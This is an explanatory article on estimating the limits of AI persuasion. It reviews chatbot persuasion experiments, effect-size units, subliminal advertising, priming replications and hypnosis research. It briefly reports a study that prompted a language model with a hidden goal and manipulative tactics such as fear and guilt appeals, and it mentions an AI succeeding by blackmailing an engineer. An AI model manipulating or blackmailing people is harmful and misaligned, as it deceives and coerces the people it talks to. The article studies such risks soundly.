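# Separating pseudoscience from evidence when estimating the limits of AI persuasion

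## Deciding what is being estimated and in what units

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, today mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe, want or do. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have studied how people persuade one another for about a century, and have recently run the same kinds of experiment with a chatbot as the persuader. Much of this work is meant to find out how far an AI could move a person with words alone, without payment, threats or force. Controlled experiments are a better guide to this than the analogies people often draw with hypnosis or neuro-linguistic programming, a 1970s system of communication and therapy techniques, both of which have a reputation for getting round a person's judgement. To use an experiment's results, a reader first has to know which effect it measured and in what unit.

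In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that many people would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be one of them. According to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026), Musk did not define "one-shotted", though the slang suggests that a single exposure would be enough. Both posts, which Tadepalli (2026) reproduces in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, point towards superpersuasion, the supposed ability of an AI to persuade far better than any human can. In the strongest version, the AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

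### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether by honest argument or trickery. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this broad sense and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their cognitive biases (the predictable errors that come with mental shortcuts) or misrepresents information. It works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Someone can manipulate a friend without lying, for example by playing on the friend's guilt.

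Coercion is getting compliance by threat or force without changing the person's mind, as when a man hands over his wallet at knifepoint. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish it from persuasion on the grounds that people can, at least in theory, resist persuasion, whereas coercion relies on "irresistible incentives". *Persuasion*, a survey of the economic evidence by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), similarly leaves out monetary incentives and outright coercion. Experiments on persuasion therefore put no limit on how often an AI could succeed by blackmailing an engineer, even though it would be using only words.

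El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are harder to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body. A chatbot that offers thirty facts, four of them false, also mixes the two. Most experiments therefore measure persuasion as a whole, and their results can't be cleanly split into rational and manipulative parts.

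Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, came closest to separating them, in tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal in both of two conditions. In one they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they told it not to deceive. On public policy topics, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when told to and in 8.8% when not, yet how many people it moved did not differ significantly. In the finance and health tests, it did better on some measures when told to use the tactics. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is thus a poor guide to how far it moves people.

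### How an experiment arrives at a number

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a design that is now typical. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

Three features make the result trustworthy. Random assignment means chance decides who gets which conversation, so on average the groups differ only in the conversation they had. A control group goes through the same procedure without the persuasion, in this study by chatting about a neutral, non-political subject, so the researchers can see how far answers would have drifted anyway. Preregistration means the researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, which stops them from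 picking whichever analysis makes the result look best.

The simplest unit is the point shift, which is the change in average agreement on the 0 to 100 scale compared with the control group. If the persuaded group goes from 50 to 62 while the control group goes from 50 to 52, the point shift is 10.

The meaning of a zero effect depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbot with one-sided information cards, which were themselves an attempt to persuade, so a zero effect means the chatbot was no more persuasive than the cards. In their health test, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did, but this doesn't show that the model had no influence.

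### Five things "the limit" can mean

The limit of AI persuasion may mean any of five quantities: the average shift in people's views after one conversation, the shift that remains months later, the change in behaviour, the effect on the most susceptible person, or the effect on a whole population. People arguing about the subject often establish one of these and then draw a conclusion about another.

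The size of a persuasive effect can depend on when it is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.4 to 3.3. No one could have inferred the second figure from the first. Effects don't have to shrink, since a conversation that led someone to read about a subject could matter more after six months than it did on the day. A limit on the effect of one conversation also doesn't apply to the combined effect of a hundred.

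Persuasion can also change what people do without much changing what they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people to sign real petitions under their own names. In the larger of the two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, while support for the petitions rose only slightly. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. This makes sense because someone whose support is already 95 out of 100 can move up only five points but can still be persuaded to sign. An upper limit on attitude change therefore does not tell us how much behaviour can change. The actions in such studies take little effort, however, so a high rate of petition signing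 is weak evidence about what it would take to make someone leave a job or break a law.

The effect on the most susceptible person is the hardest of the five to estimate, because no experiment observes an individual's effect. Each participant either has the persuasive conversation or does not, so we never learn how the same person would have answered in the other case. Experiments show only group averages, and very different patterns can produce the same average. A mean shift of 10 points could come from everybody moving 10, or from one person in ten moving the full 100 while the others stay put. If nobody moves the wrong way, that average does mean that at most a tenth of the group swung from one end of the scale to the other. But if one person in 100,000 would swing that far, that person would add only a thousandth of a point to the mean, and a study of a few thousand people would most likely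 not include anyone like that. Researchers also cannot defensibly induce real harm in order to measure it, as Akbulut and colleagues note.

The effect on a whole population is the effect on each listener multiplied by the share of people who listen. Tadepalli cites one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections whose AI chatbots got a reply from 1.7% of the voters they targeted. If each of those conversations had shifted opinion by 10 points, average opinion among the targeted voters would have moved by 0.17 points. Rival campaigns with equally good chatbots might also cancel each other out, leaving large effects on individuals and almost none on the result. Conversely, a one-point shift that is negligible in any single person can decide a close vote if it reaches everybody.

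Altman's forecast compares AI with human persuaders. Measured by the average shift after one text conversation, AI has already passed them. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. Musk's forecast is about individuals whom one exposure would overturn. An AI's average effect doesn't show whether it can do that, because the best persuader in the world on average could still overturn nobody, and a mediocre one could overturn a few people.

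### Units and conversions

Researchers use "points" both for movement along an agreement scale and for a change in the share of people who do something. A shift of 12.9 points in agreement does not mean that 12.9% of people changed their minds. Points can also measure a share of money. In a fundraising experiment by the same team, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of a £1 bonus, or about 21 pence more per person than in the control group.

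Studies that use different scales are usually compared by expressing their effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread. The effect size d is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation. A 10-point shift is a d of 0.4 if answers have a standard deviation of 25, but 0.25 if the standard deviation is 40, so the same shift gives a smaller d on a subject that divides people more. In the petition experiments, support rose by 0.15 standard deviations. If the answers, on a seven-step scale, had a standard deviation of 1.5 steps, that would be a rise of less than a quarter of a step.

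Older research in psychology often reports a correlation instead. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together, for example whether a person received a treatment and how that person scored afterwards. For two groups of equal size it converts to standard deviations by

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

An r of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35 (0.34 divided by 0.985). If scores are normally distributed, the average treated person scores higher than about 64% of the control group. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in scores associated with the treatment, which is about 3% here and sounds negligible. Both descriptions are correct, so a writer can make the same effect look large or small by choosing between them.

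Converting r to d makes sense only when r relates a treatment to its outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues also report an r of 0.05 between the effects on attitudes and the effects on signing across the 15 versions of their first petition experiment. That r measures how well one effect predicted the other, so converting it to a d would be meaningless. The correlation is also imprecise. In their second experiment it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, and with so few cases the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Better evidence that the two effects differ comes from the strategy of giving facts about the issue, which was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures.

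Odds ratios are the measure most often misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), an experiment with an older OpenAI model, reports that when GPT-4 had personal details about the person it was debating, it raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by 81.2% relative to human opponents. That is an odds ratio of 1.81, which does not mean that the model persuaded 81% more people. The gain also depends on the starting chance, so readers need that figure to estimate how many people changed. With an odds ratio of 1.81, a starting chance of 50% rises to 64.4%, a gain of about 14 percentage points. The study's confidence interval, from 26% to 161% higher odds, would raise the same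 50% to between 56% and 72%. A starting chance of 5% would rise only to 8.7% with an odds ratio of 1.81.

Economists prefer the persuasion rate, the share of people not already convinced whom a message convinces. If a message reaches everyone in a group and support rises from 40% to 45%, it has convinced 5 of every 60 people who were not already supporters, or about 8%. When the message reaches only part of the group, the formula in DellaVigna and Gentzkow also divides by the share it reached. A small change in the total can therefore reflect a strong effect on the few people the message could have moved. In their hypothetical example, a mailing reaches 10% of households and raises election turnout by one percentage point, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

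The calculation assumes that the message causes nobody to withdraw support. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) makes clear that there is also a second reasonable measure. Dividing the same 5 people by the 45 who end up in support gives 11%, the share of supporters who would not have supported without the message. A campaign deciding whether to send another mailing needs the 8%, while an investigator asking how much of a movement's support came from propaganda needs the 11%.

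Both rates need an outcome with two values, such as voting or not voting, so responses on a scale must first be split at some point. In conversations run by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Some opponents would have crossed the middle of the scale even after an unrelated chat, so the 48% is not yet a persuasion rate. If 10% would have done so, the persuasion rate would be 38 out of the remaining 90, or 42%.

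## Checking whether a claimed technique of influence works

An effect size is worth interpreting only if the technique has an effect at all. Six checks, taken in this order, show whether it does:

1. Turn the claim into a prediction that could fail.
2. Compare people who get the technique with people who get everything except its supposed active ingredient.
3. Keep participants and scorers from knowing who got which.
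4. Measure what people do as well as what they report.
5. Look for failures that nobody published.
6. Look for successes by researchers who had no part in the original work.

The checks apply to any claimed technique, including brainwashing and psychographic advertising, which tailors advertisements to people's personalities. Subliminal messages, which people see too briefly or hear too faintly to notice, are a good worked example because researchers have applied all six checks to them or to closely related claims.

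### Making a prediction that could fail

In 1957 James Vicary, an American advertising man, announced that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coke" onto a cinema screen every five seconds during a film, too fast for anyone to notice. He claimed that Coke sales rose by 18% and popcorn sales by almost 58% among thousands of filmgoers over six weeks. Pratkanis (1992), in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*, recounts that Britain and Australia responded by banning subliminal advertising, although Vicary never published an account of the experiment.

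The idea that hidden messages act on the unconscious is compatible with any result, but a prediction that people will buy more popcorn can fail. When the president of a psychological testing company challenged Vicary to an independently supervised trial, purchases of Coke and popcorn did not change.

In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Phone Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night programme. Telephone use did not go up, and nobody rang the station. When the broadcaster invited viewers to guess the message, close to 500 wrote in. None guessed correctly, but almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the show, apparently because they expected a message about food or drink. If the broadcaster had not chosen telephone calls as its measure in advance, it could have presented the reports of hunger and thirst as evidence that the technique worked.

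Vicary backed down in 1962, though accounts differ on how far. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* says he confessed that the experiment was "a gimmick", and Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002), in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, write that he never flashed anything. Pratkanis also calls the experiment a fabrication, but he quotes a milder admission from Vicary's interview, that his company had done no research beyond what it needed to file for a patent and that the amount of data he had was "too small to be meaningful". On any of these accounts, Vicary had no evidence for his sales figures.

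### Taking away only the active ingredient

In the 1970s, the best-selling author Wilson Bryan Key reported showing more than a thousand people a gin advertisement that, he said, had the word "sex" hidden in the ice cubes. Of these, 62% said the advertisement made them feel "aroused", "romantic" or "sensuous". Pratkanis points out that Key had no control group. The same advertisement without the hidden word might have had the same effect, or a stronger one, so we can't tell from the 62% whether the hidden word had any effect.

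A control group also has to have the same expectations as the group that gets the technique, because what people believe about their situation can change how they respond to a request. Martin Orne, an American psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, gives an example in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). He asked some casual acquaintances for a favour, and when he then told them to do five push-ups, they typically asked "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in an experiment, typically asked "Where?" when he told them to do the same.

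"Demand characteristics" is Orne's term for the cues in an experiment that reveal what is expected of participants and so shape what they do. He noticed how strong these cues were while looking for a task that people would refuse unless hypnotized. His team gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each needing 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the volunteers did. Other volunteers had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they also kept going for hours. When asked why, they gave explanations such as that it must be a test of endurance. Orne called this work highly informal, and each group had only three or four people, so it gives no reliable rate of obedience. But it shows how much people may do in a laboratory without any special technique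 of influence.

Orne then tested demand characteristics in a controlled experiment. Other researchers had reported that sensory deprivation (cutting off most sight, sound and touch) disturbed people's thinking and perception. Orne's team left people alone for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. One group first signed alarming release forms and had a red "panic button" in the room. The team told the other group, which had no button, that they were only the controls. Nobody underwent sensory deprivation, yet the groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures. Six of the differences were statistically significant, though by a lenient standard (a 10% risk of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%). The button and the forms had produced some of the effects researchers had been attributing to deprivation. In hypnosis research,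 the equivalent precaution is the simulator control, a comparison group told to pretend to be hypnotised.

The problem also applies to experiments with chatbots. Orne observed that when people take the same test twice with something in between, even "the dullest college student" realises that the researchers expect a change. Participants who rate a policy, hear a chatbot argue for it and rate it again get a much stronger cue of this kind than a control group that chats about something neutral. Some of the 12.9-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured could therefore come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. That would not easily explain why the AI was more persuasive than human debaters, since the people who talked to the debaters got the same cue.

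### Keeping people from knowing who got what

In 1996 the psychologist John Bargh and two colleagues reported that students who unscrambled sentences containing words about old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. This is social priming, the idea that a passing cue can change people's behaviour without their realising it. The students could see the words, so the cue was not subliminal. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives the effect as 1.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.79 in another, each with just 30 students.

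Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2012 with a larger sample and an objective measure of walking speed. They then ran the experiment again, leading some experimenters to expect that primed students would walk slowly and others to expect that they would walk fast. The primed students slowed down only when the experimenter expected it. The experimenters' own stopwatch readings followed their expectations even more closely. An experimenter who knows who got the technique can bias a result in two ways, by treating people differently and by misreading what they do. Bargh replied that in his own study neither the experimenter nor the timekeeper had known which words each student saw. If so, experimenters' expectations do not explain his result, but Doyen's team still failed to reproduce it.

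Experiments on subliminal self-help tapes controlled for expectations by swapping the labels. By around 1990, such tapes were an industry worth more than $50 million. *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues, 1991) tested tapes sold as improving either memory or self-esteem. In the first experiment, as described by Pratkanis, one of the researchers, all the tapes played classical music and, according to the manufacturer, also carried inaudible messages such as "I have high self-worth and high self-esteem." Volunteers took tests of memory and self-esteem, listened at home every day for five weeks, and then took the tests again. Half of them had a mislabeled tape, so some who thought they were working on their memory were hearing the self-esteem tape, and vice versa.

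This design separates the effect of the hidden messages from the effect of expectation. If the messages work, people with the memory tape should improve in memory whatever the label says, but if expectation causes the gains, people should improve in whatever the label promises. Across three experiments with 237 people, neither kind of tape produced its claimed effect. Everyone's memory and self-esteem scores rose somewhat, which Greenwald and colleagues attributed to a general placebo effect, though practice at the tests could also explain it. More than a third of the participants wrongly believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

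A manufacturer that only surveyed its customers would have found many satisfied ones, so researchers need to measure more than what people report. Studies that measure behaviour, such as push-ups or walking speed, still need the other checks.

### Finding the failures and the independent successes

Publication bias is the tendency for successful results to be published while failures go unpublished. Suppose 200 teams test a technique that does nothing. By chance, about five will find an effect in the hoped-for direction that meets the usual standard of statistical significance. If journals publish only those five, readers will see five successes and no failures.

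Significant results from small experiments are especially likely to overestimate an effect. With 15 people in each group, as in Bargh's experiments, the groups have to differ by about 0.75 standard deviations for the result to count as significant. If the true effect were 0.4 standard deviations, every significant result in the predicted direction would be an overestimate. Replication Index calculates that with a true effect of 0.42, an experiment of that size would find a significant effect only about 20% of the time, so two in a row would do so about 4% of the time.

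Failed replications can also be hard to spot in print. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues repeated the comparison between students primed with old age and unprimed students, and found differences of only 0.25 and 0.29 standard deviations, neither significant. But students whom they also asked to judge a particular old person, the Dutch Queen Mother, walked faster than the others. The researchers presented this contrast as their main finding and explained away the missing original effect, and Bargh later cited the paper to support his own. Other failures were never published. In a 2012 blog post, the psychologist Matthew Lieberman mentioned that his laboratory had one and that he knew of several more.

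A meta-analysis of all the published studies does not solve the problem, because bias in the studies also biases their average. Statistical corrections help, but they rely on assumptions about which results are missing. Replication Index's corrected estimate for the elderly-priming studies published by 2012 is 0.42 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71, so the true effect could be almost anything from zero to large. Later preregistered studies of priming, which are much harder to hide or reinterpret, found an average effect of 0.02.

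It also matters who repeats an experiment. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications. When an original author took part, 12 of 18 replications succeeded, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. None of the other 52 succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03. Defenders of priming argue that its effects depend on subtle conditions that outsiders may fail to recreate, but even if they are right, a technique that works only for its discoverers is of little use to others.

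### Flashing drinks at thirsty people

Subliminal messages have some effects. *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion* (Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski, 1999) distinguishes subliminal perception, or registering something without being aware of it, from subliminal persuasion, or being moved by it. The evidence for perception is much better. In one experiment the paper describes, people saw irregular shapes five times each, for a thousandth of a second each time. Later they could not tell these shapes from new ones, but they preferred the old ones 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

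Such effects usually fade fast. Anthony Greenwald, who also led the study of the tapes, found in the laboratory that a hidden word influenced people's responses only if the task followed within a tenth of a second and they had to answer quickly (University of Washington, *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior*, 1996). Some effects last longer. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* (2013), Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues found that people recognised a brand's name about 25 milliseconds faster if they had seen its barely visible logo five seconds earlier.

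The best evidence for anything like Vicary's claim comes from people who already want a drink. Strahan and colleagues asked 81 students to go without food and drink for three hours, fed them biscuits, and then let half of them have water. During a word task, the researchers flashed either "thirst" and "dry" or two neutral words for 16 milliseconds each. The students then tasted two very sweet drinks, and an experimenter measured how much each student drank without knowing which words that student had been shown. Those shown the thirst words drank more but did not report feeling thirstier, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

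The effect seemed to come from the thirsty students, but it was not significantly larger in them than in the rest (p = 0.15), so the study did not show that thirst matters. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) reported a similar pattern with a brand name. Flashing "Lipton Ice" made people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were thirsty. Muscarella and colleagues caution that the advertising experiments used weak checks on awareness, so some participants may have seen more than the researchers thought.

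Attempts to repeat the brand effect have had mixed results. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found it in thirsty people who chose a drink straight away, but not when 15 minutes passed between the flash and the choice. Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, saw hints of it in a first experiment with 230 people, but no effect in a second with 146 people whom the researchers had made as thirsty as they could. If the effect exists, it lasts a few minutes and steers people who already want a drink towards a particular one.

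### Four possible verdicts

A technique is refuted when a fair test, large enough to detect the claimed effect, does not find it, as happened with the self-help tapes. A null result rules out only effects large enough for the test to detect, so the width of the confidence interval matters. The independent replications of social priming are unusually decisive because the confidence interval for their average effect extends no higher than 0.03 standard deviations.

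Key never properly tested his hidden word, because his study could not have shown whether it worked. Techniques known only from anecdotes have not been properly tested either. The sensible guess about an untested technique's effect comes from similar techniques that researchers have tested, so the lack of a proper test is not a reason to keep an open mind about enormous effects.

The preference for shapes glimpsed too briefly to recognise is real but small. The brand effect in thirsty people might also be real but small, or it might not exist.

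An effect can also be real but have an ordinary cause. The owners of the tapes did come to believe that they had improved, because of what was on the label. People mistake this kind of effect for a special power more often than any other, because they can see it for themselves. A technique that does nothing gives them little to notice, and a small effect shows up only in a careful experiment, but ordinary causes such as trust, expectation and politeness can produce large, visible effects. People who see these effects don't see a control group, which would help them check whether the technique was the cause.

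Before crediting a technique with making people comply, a researcher has to find out how many would have complied anyway in that setting. *On the construct of hypnosis* (Orne, 1980) describes a demonstration Orne used to give in lectures, in which he asked one student for his left shoe, another for his watch and a third for his wallet. They all complied, and were puzzled when he asked whether they had been hypnotised. He pointed out that if he had hypnotised them first, everyone would have taken the same behaviour as proof that they were under his control.

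The student really did hand over his wallet, so the effect matters even though its cause was ordinary. Orne got the wallet because students trust a lecturer to have a good reason for an odd request. A forecaster should therefore ask how far people would extend the same trust to a chatbot.

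## Reading the evidence on hypnosis

Hypnosis is a procedure in which one person gives another a series of suggestions, usually after a routine meant to relax them and focus their attention. A suggestion is a statement that invites a person to experience something as happening by itself, such as an arm growing heavy. Unlike the hidden messages on the self-help tapes, suggestions can change what people feel and perceive, sometimes a great deal. But people who cite hypnosis as evidence for superpersuasion usually mean that it can make people do things they would otherwise refuse. The best-known experiments on that claim used a venomous snake and a beaker of acid, and they turned out to be a better measure of how much people trust scientists than of what hypnosis can make them do.

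### How researchers measure suggestibility

A hypnosis session normally opens with an induction, in which the hypnotist may ask the person to stare at a fixed point, relax one group of muscles after another and feel drowsy. The hypnotist then gives suggestions, and people differ widely in how strongly they respond. Psychologists call this responsiveness suggestibility and measure it with a standard series of test items.

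The most widely used tests include the Stanford scales and the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility, which adapts one of the Stanford scales for groups. Both are scored from 0 to 12. In a typical item, the hypnotist suggests that an outstretched arm is getting heavy, and the person passes if the hand sinks by six inches or more. In harder items, the hypnotist suggests hallucinations or forgetting. Moving the arm on purpose does not count as a genuine response. According to *How is hypnosis measured?*, a page on the hypnosis research website Hypnosis and Suggestion, the arm should feel as if it is moving by itself, and several scales include direct questions about this.

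Researchers usually treat suggestibility scores of 0 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 12 as high. According to *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* (2020), suggestibility is a stable trait that follows a normal distribution, with most people near the middle. Medical News Today reports that about 15% of people are highly receptive. Training may raise a person's score somewhat, but a hypnotist mostly has to work with the suggestibility people already have.

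### How much the induction adds

People respond to the same suggestions almost as strongly without a hypnotic induction as with one, according to *Imaginative Suggestibility and Hypnotizability* (Kirsch and Braffman, 2001). *Modification of suggestibility*, from Hypnosis and Suggestion, reports that six studies have made this comparison and consistently found that the induction adds only one or two points on a 12-point scale. If hypnosis gave the hypnotist a special power, the induction should add much more.

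The psychologist John Kihlstrom, who thinks hypnosis involves a change in consciousness, disagrees that this is small. In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*, he cites a 1961 experiment in which André Weitzenhoffer and a colleague tested people on 17 suggestions with and without an induction. From the published data, Kihlstrom puts the effect of the induction at 0.80 standard deviations. He calculated the same figure from experiments that Clark Hull published in 1933, and said of that result that most psychologists "would kill for an effect that large".

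The two sides may be describing the same effect in different units. When the same people take a test twice, a researcher can divide the average gain by the standard deviation of the individual gains, which is often much smaller than the standard deviation of the scores. For the 1961 experiment, Kihlstrom reports a correlation of 0.79 between people's scores with and without the induction. If he calculated his 0.80 from individual gains, and scores were equally spread in both conditions, it converts to ordinary standard deviations like this:

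0.80 × √(2 − 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.52

On a 12-point scale with a standard deviation of three points, that would be a gain of about a point and a half, in the middle of the range that the six studies found. For a similar experiment, Kihlstrom reports an effect of 0.64 when each person is compared with themselves and 0.42 when one group is compared with another. By either measure, an induction affects how strongly someone responds far less than that person's own suggestibility does.

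Much of the gain may also come from the word "hypnosis". *Can Any Procedure Be Hypnosis?* (Kekecs, Csikos and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that separated the label from the procedure. In one, people responded more to suggestions when the experimenter called the situation hypnosis than when he called the same situation a control procedure. In another, suggestions of pain relief worked as well after a dummy pill described as "a hypnotic drug that increases suggestibility" as after a standard induction. White noise presented as a hypnotic technique also relieved pain as well as a conventional induction, though people felt slightly less deeply hypnotised. However, an induction based on fake brain-wave readings produced slightly lower scores than real inductions did.

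Kihlstrom repeats a favourite story of Martin Orne's about George Estabrooks, who in the 1920s recorded a hypnotic induction so that every participant would hear the same words. One day he put on the record, left the room and came back to find his subject deeply hypnotised. He later discovered that he had played a record of a Swiss yodeller. The story may have been embellished over the years, but it fits the experimental evidence that a suggestible person who expects to be hypnotised needs little help from the hypnotist.

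### Pain and the names of colours

The largest body of evidence for real effects concerns pain. *The effectiveness of hypnosis for pain relief* (Thompson et al., 2019) combined 85 experiments in which researchers caused 3,632 healthy volunteers brief pain, for example with cold, heat or electric shocks. It estimated how much hypnosis reduced pain at each level of suggestibility, with and without a direct suggestion of pain relief.

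| Suggestibility | Pain reduction with a direct suggestion of relief | Pain reduction without one |
|---|---|---|
| High | 42% | 25% |
| Medium | 29% | 12% |
| Low | 17% | 0.5% (not significant) |

Volunteers who had not been hypnotised rated their pain at about 5.5 out of 10, so a 42% reduction is about 2.3 points. Doctors usually count a 30% drop as a meaningful improvement. Hypnotised volunteers also put up with more pain before asking to stop. This is harder to explain as politeness than a lower rating is, though a person who wants to please the experimenter can also hold out longer.

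Most of these experiments compared hypnosis with doing nothing, so the percentages include the effects of relaxation, distraction and expecting relief. They also relied heavily on highly suggestible people. Of the studies that Thompson and colleagues could sort by suggestibility, 43 had a highly suggestible group and only 15 had a medium one, although medium scores are more common in the population.

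Trials with patients have found much smaller effects. *A Systematic Review of Hypnosis for Clinical Pain Relief* (Yim and Derbyshire, 2026) covered 106 randomised trials on pain from causes such as surgery, burns, childbirth and fibromyalgia, excluding trials that had picked patients for high or low suggestibility. Compared with a waiting list, a placebo or usual care, hypnosis reduced pain by 0.33 standard deviations, or less than one point on a ten-point scale. In 14 trials with 940 patients that compared hypnosis with relaxation, its advantage was 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.42 in favour of hypnosis to 0.16 against it. *Adjunctive use of hypnosis for clinical pain* (2024) found that adding hypnosis to usual care for chronic pain made no difference when the comparison group got as much time and attention.

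These results are compatible with the larger ones from the laboratory. A few people can get a great deal of relief from a well-chosen suggestion, while the average patient gets about as much relief as they would from learning to relax. An estimate of what hypnosis can do therefore has to specify which people it applies to and what hypnosis is being compared with.

The Stroop test provides evidence that depends less on what people report. Participants see the names of colours printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. When the word "red" appears in blue, they are slower to answer "blue", because skilled readers find it hard not to read the word. In 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues suggested to hypnotised people that they could not make sense of the words. In Kihlstrom's account, the suggestion eliminated this delay, which psychologists had assumed people could not prevent.

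Later experiments showed that hypnosis was not needed for this, and that the hypnotist had shown people how to use an ability they already had. In 2006 Raz and others got the same effect without an induction, as long as the participants were suggestible. In 2021 Bence Palfi and colleagues tested highly suggestible people in three conditions: participants were given the suggestion that the words would be meaningless symbols, asked to imagine the words as gibberish, or just told to do their best. The suggestion and the deliberate imagining reduced the interference equally, but people who followed the suggestion felt that the change was happening to them, while those who imagined it felt that they were doing it themselves. Kihlstrom also mentions a study in which 15 minutes of breathing meditation had a similar effect.

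### A special state or a familiar role

Psychologists have long disagreed about why suggestions work. Some think hypnosis puts people into a special state of consciousness. Others think people respond because they expect to, want to and have learned how a hypnotised person behaves. Kirsch and Braffman argue that four factors completely account for differences in how people respond under hypnosis: their response to suggestion without hypnosis, their expectations, their motivation and their reaction time.

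Orne (1959), in *The nature of hypnosis*, tested how much expectations shape behavior under hypnosis by inventing a symptom. He gave two matched psychology classes at Boston University essentially the same lecture on hypnosis, with a demonstration by the same three people. In one class, the demonstrators' dominant hand went rigid while the other hand stayed limp. No one had ever observed this as a natural feature of hypnosis, but the students could not have known that. Volunteers from both classes were later hypnotized, most of them about a month after the lecture. The experimenter did not know which lecture each volunteer had attended or whether they were right- or left-handed, so he could not have hinted at what to do.

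Five of the nine volunteers who had seen the false symptom developed it, compared with none of the nine from the other class. A difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Some volunteers in both classes went rigid in both hands, which Orne attributed to the experimenter's repeated testing of their hands. If people can pick up a symptom from one lecture, they can also come to believe from novels and films that a hypnotised person has to obey.

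Expectations did not explain everything Orne saw. To investigate the rest, he developed the simulator control, in which some people only pretended to be hypnotised and the hypnotist did not know who they were. The pretenders flinched less at electric shocks than the hypnotised people did, although Orne had expected pain to expose them. When he tried to tell the two groups apart, he was wrong about 20% of the time.

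One test did separate the hypnotised people from the pretenders. Orne told hypnotised people to hallucinate a colleague in an empty chair, then asked them to turn round and say who was standing behind them, where the real colleague stood. Nearly all of them saw both versions of him and were not much troubled by it. Of about 30 pretenders, only two acted as if they saw two of him. Most of the rest refused to see or recognise the man behind them, reasoning that he could not be in two places. The hypnotised people seem to have had an experience that the pretenders did not guess at, even though both groups otherwise behaved much alike.

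Orne also tested the claim that hypnosis gives people unusual strength. He asked nine deeply hypnotised people to hold a kilogram weight at arm's length while imagining that it was resting on a table. Within half an hour, he asked them to do it again awake. He told them that other people had held the weight for at least as long as they just had, and offered small payments that rose to $1.60. Eight of the nine held it longer awake, even though they had already done the task once. The ninth gave up early, but the next day, with more encouragement, held it for over ten minutes, compared with about six under hypnosis. Orne admitted that his own expectations might have helped people do better awake. Even so, the result shows that a comparison group needs to be as motivated as the hypnotised one, because otherwise the effects of extra effort can be mistaken for effects of hypnosis.

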